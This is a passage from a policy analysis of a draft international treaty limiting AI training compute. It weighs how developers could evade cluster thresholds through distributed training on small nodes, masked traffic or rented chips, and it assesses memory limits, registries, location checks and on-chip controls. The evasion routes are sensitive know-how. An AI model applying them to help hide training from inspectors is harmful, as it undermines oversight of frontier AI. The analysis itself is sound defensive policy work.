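The nodes in Rahman's simulation need 14 to 16 bytes of memory per model parameter. A node of 50 A100s stays below 16 H100-equivalents in computing rate, but it has 4,000 GB of memory, enough to train a model with about 250 billion parameters. Sixteen H100s have almost the same 16-bit computing rate but can only train a model with about 91 billion parameters.

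A small model makes poorer use of a large training run. With 10^25 FLOP, a 250-billion-parameter model can be trained on about 27 tokens per parameter, close to the usual 20. A 91-billion-parameter model would be trained on about 200, which wastes much of the computation. Spreading a larger model over several nodes would avoid this waste but require slow exchanges within every step.

The table applies both limits to hardware that Rahman lists. The last two columns follow from his figures.

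| Chip | Chips allowed by the computing limit | Memory of that node | Chips allowed by both limits | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 | 5.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 GB | 10 | 6.1 |
| Google TPU v5p | 34 | 3,230 GB | 13 | 6.0 |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 | 8.0 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 | 16.0 |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 GB | 17 | 15.8 |

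### How much the memory limit adds to the cost

Rahman estimates that the limit would force a developer to run about five times as many nodes to train a model of the same quality. It would also raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50 per cent, from $31 million to about $46 million in his 34-node case. MIRI's blog post, published seven weeks before his paper, gives the same figure for nodes but says the cost "nearly doubles". It refers to frontier-scale models in general, so the two cost estimates may be for different models. Neither text lists the networks it compares. For A100s, the cut from 50 chips per node to 16 accounts for a threefold increase in nodes, and the rest may come from the lower efficiency of training more copies.

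The limit has no effect on nodes built from H100s, because 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 GB of memory and the limit covers only clusters with more. In Rahman's results, the cheapest networks for both 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP consist of such nodes. The amendment therefore leaves the cost of breaking MIRI's training limit at $1.6 million.

A developer could also avoid most of the extra cost at 10^25 FLOP by paying for faster internet. At 1 Gbit/s, Rahman's cheapest network has 16 nodes of 16 H100s, all within the memory limit, and costs $13 million. Its quality-adjusted compute is only 11 per cent lower than that of the 34 nodes at 100 Mbit/s. His 50 per cent figure is therefore best read as the extra cost to a developer with slow connections.

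The limit also leaves out the server's ordinary memory. Existing training software can keep the 32-bit values there, so only 4 of the 16 bytes per parameter stay on the chip. In principle, 16 H100s could then train a model with more than 250 billion parameters, although each step would take longer.

### Who would have to register

Rahman is inconsistent about who the amendment would affect. He recommends a limit of 1,280 GB, but writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more, "usually 17 or more specialized AI chips", would have to register. Seventeen H100s have only 1,360 GB. The treaty text uses 1,280 GB, so a cluster with 2,000 GB would have to register.

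Rahman expects the memory limit to place little burden on honest users, since a standard server with eight 80 GB chips has only 640 GB. But newer chips have more memory. An eight-chip server using AMD's MI300X, which has 192 GB per chip, has 1,536 GB and exceeds the limit, even though its computing rate is only about 10.6 H100-equivalents. Rahman would exempt farms of graphics cards because they use a different type of memory, but the treaty says only "accelerator memory". Under that wording, 54 cards with 24 GB each would be enough to require registration.

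Memory is much easier to check than bandwidth. The manufacturer fixes a chip's memory when building it, so an inspector can read the model numbers and add up the total, which doesn't change if someone swaps cables or software. According to Scher and colleagues, two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips use, and the draft would monitor their factories. That monitoring would help officials account for new chips, but an inspector would still have to find a small site before counting what is in it.

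### The joint-use test

The draft's joint-use test, for chips "networked to perform workloads together", covers chips split across sites whenever the sites cooperate. MIRI accepts that this test is hard to enforce, because an owner whose node was discovered could deny doing anything wrong.

Internet traffic is weak evidence of joint use. Most of it is encrypted, so an observer sees only how much data moves and between which addresses. Rahman notes that a developer could vary the transfer rate, add pauses, and route the data through private networks or central servers so that the nodes never contact each other directly.

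The machines would provide better evidence, because each one needs a copy of the model, software that merges updates, and the address of at least one other machine. If two machines held nearly identical parameters from the same stage of training, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation. An inspector would have to reach both before the owner erased or locked the disks.

The draft gives inspectors the least access to the sites where they would need this evidence. Scher and colleagues provide for continuous checks on how chips are used, including rerunning some of the declared work to see whether it matches the declaration. These checks apply only at declared clusters, and a small site doesn't have to be declared unless it is used together with other sites. To look inside an undeclared site, inspectors would need the owner's government to act or the treaty's Executive Council to approve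 a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection.

"Workloads" also covers more than training, so a company with inference servers in Ohio and Finland might fall under the test if both sites served the same customers. Three hospitals with eight H100s each would fall under it if they jointly trained a small diagnostic model without sharing patient records, because they have 24 chips in total.

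A narrower test could cover only machines that contribute to the same training run. The draft already defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters. This test would exempt the inference servers but still cover the hospitals. It would also have to specify whether a site that only produces attempts for reinforcement learning counts as contributing.

### The ban on breaking up clusters

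Under Article V, governments may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid registration. Owners of small unmonitored groups may not rotate their chips among sites to defeat monitoring. The ban would apply if a company with 24 H100s moved half of them to another address to escape the treaty. It is less clear whether the ban would apply to a developer who bought 34 lots of 16 H100s and had each lot delivered to a different address, because those chips would never have formed a cluster.

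The ban also depends on why the owner moved the chips. A company may divide a cluster because a lease has ended or a building has run out of power. American banking law similarly makes it a crime to split cash deposits to avoid a bank's report to the government. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report. They at least have the bank's dated record of every deposit to work from.

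The MIRI draft would create comparable records for chips in registered clusters. Before moving these chips, owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body, and inspectors could watch the transfer. The ban therefore matters most in the first 120 days, before the register is complete.

A reference date would reduce the need to prove intent. Chips that formed one cluster on the day governments announced the treaty could continue to count together until an unrelated buyer acquired some of them. Officials would then only have to establish where the chips were on that day. The rule would also burden honest owners, because a company that separated its machines for ordinary reasons would still have to register both halves.

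### Totals by owner

An aggregate threshold needs no proof of joint use or intent if one owner holds all the chips. The developer with 34 sites has 544 H100-equivalents, whether or not it uses them together.

A regulator could derive the threshold directly from a limit on training. In Rahman's simulation, chips run at about 40 per cent of their maximum rate for up to 740 days. In 8-bit arithmetic, the number of H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in that time is

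10^24 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 740 × 86,400) ≈ 20

The same calculation gives about 200 H100s for 10^25 FLOP and 2,000 for 10^26. An owner with fewer chips could not reach the limit in 740 days at that rate, and splitting the chips between sites would only make training less efficient.

A threshold of 20 would burden honest owners. It would cover a university with eight H100s in each of three departments, even if the departments never worked together. Exceeding an ownership total could have lighter consequences than exceeding a per-site threshold, with owners required to report their chips but only large sites monitored. At 2025 prices 200 H100s cost about $6 million, so a reporting threshold at that level would mostly affect organisations that already keep an inventory of expensive equipment.

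The rule would also have to count rented chips, or a developer could rent 16 H100s from each of 34 cloud companies and have a total of zero. The air-pollution rules offer a model for grouping subsidiaries with their parent, but they don't deal with customers who rent capacity by the hour.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, told Transformer that fears about training across several sites were overstated, because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model. Cloud companies record how much computing power each customer uses, and could share those records to identify a customer who had split a run among several providers. Ansari describes a proposal for each provider to count a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the customer approached a limit, without seeing the customer's data or code.

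Transformer adds that linking small sites would take so much new fibre that the construction would reveal them, but low-communication training can use existing connections.

A total by owner also does not account for separate owners who cooperate, as the contributors to Covenant-72B did. A regulator would have to cover such a project with the joint-use test or a rule about the model itself.

### Chip registries and location checks

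The register in the MIRI draft would not be enough to calculate these totals. It lists serial numbers only for chips in covered clusters, so a company with 15 H100s at each of 100 sites might not appear in it. Scher and colleagues considered registering every powerful chip and every sale. They decided against it partly because they expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for once the clusters are registered, but those few could still be enough for the 34-node network.

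Registering new chips is the easier part. Ansari judges that a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. The MIRI draft would track each new AI chip from the factory until its owner installed it in a declared cluster. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't remove working chips from the total by calling them scrap.

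Older chips are harder to trace because sales records list only the first buyer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites evidence that smugglers have moved AI chips on a large scale into countries under export controls. It suggests that chips could prove their location, which would let an honest owner show that it still had them.

The most developed method measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most

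300,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 150 km

away. According to Ansari, the researchers who studied this method most closely put the cost at under $1 million over several years, for a network of several dozen servers. H100s may already contain the secure hardware it needs.

Locating a chip to within a radius of 150 kilometres can show that it has not left the country, but not which building it is in. The round-trip times of two servers five kilometres apart differ by at most 33 millionths of a second, and ordinary network equipment can add more delay than that. Location checks would therefore help keep a register accurate but would be of little use for a co-location test.

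Rahman writes that location checks on enough chips would rule out distributed training, because authorities could find the nodes and would notice if many chips stopped replying. This seems too strong for the delay method alone. It would identify a chip's city but not its address, and knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is doing. A chip may also stop replying because its owner has switched it off. The checks would be more useful with ownership records, because officials could then see that one developer had chips in 34 places.

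Manufacturers would need a reason to add these features. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt exported hardware with those features from new restrictions (CNAS, 2024).

### Fast links only within an approved group

In a 2024 paper for the research organisation RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set", which would build a networking test into the chips by limiting their fast links to an approved group. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes one way to do this, in which chips encrypt the data they send to one another. The encryption would also protect the model from theft.

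Rahman's own results suggest that the fixed set would not block the communication between nodes that DiLoCo depends on, although he writes that it would do so directly. Ansari traces one version of the idea, with a limit of 1 GB/s outside the group, to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. That limit is 8 Gbit/s, or 80 times the speed of the connections in the simulation. Google's 12-billion-parameter run across four regions used links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which would also have been within the limit.

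A much lower limit could work, but it would interfere with ordinary use. At 10 Mbit/s, Rahman's cheapest network for 10^25 FLOP costs $2.79 billion instead of $31 million, but a node would need 40 hours to load a finished model with 91 billion parameters. The limit would also have to cover the link between each chip and its server's main processor, because the processor can forward data anywhere. That link also carries the training data and customers' requests.

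Ansari found no analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training without restricting legitimate supercomputing. He also quotes *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which warns that the fixed set's "long-term utility is increasingly questionable" because of progress in distributed training. The paper still recommends developing the fixed set to reduce risk while engineers work on more flexible controls.

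The fixed set would be more useful against a large hidden cluster. If approved groups could have no more than 16 H100s, an owner with 75,000 in one building would have to run them as about 4,700 separate groups. Because the links between groups would be faster than household broadband, training would be more efficient than in Rahman's scattered network, but still less efficient than on an ordinary cluster.

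Honest operators would need approval whenever a group changed, which could happen often. Rahman notes that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or nearly eight a day. If even some of these failures required a new chip, a slow approval process would leave expensive machines idle.

Offline licensing, a companion proposal from the same RAND paper, does not depend on bandwidth. A chip would need a licence that expired after a set time, and Ansari reports that one design would cut an unlicensed chip's performance to 1 per cent of normal. A regulator could refuse to license more than a certain number of chips for one owner, however slow the links between them. Current chips have neither feature. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop, with more time needed to produce new chips or upgrade old ones.

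### Rahman's ranking of countermeasures

Rahman rates how well six measures would work if governments implemented them. The burden of a measure is its cost to people who are not training models across several sites.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
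| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Bandwidth caps get a high rating against private developers because very slow links make training so expensive. Rahman still rejects them because a developer could put nodes among ordinary homes, so the cap would have to apply to everyone.

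The ratings are his judgements, and he gives no scoring method. The medium rating for the memory limit looks generous, since nodes of 16 H100s stay within it. He values the limit partly because more nodes are harder to keep secret, but the limit adds this difficulty only if the developer has to add nodes.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission already runs a whistleblower programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and Rahman notes that the Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. MIRI assumes that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes, so many that its operators could not rely on every technician to stay silent. But the largest network in Rahman's results has 4,706 nodes, and the one that reaches 10^25 FLOP over 1 Gbit/s connections has 16, which a few trusted employees could install.
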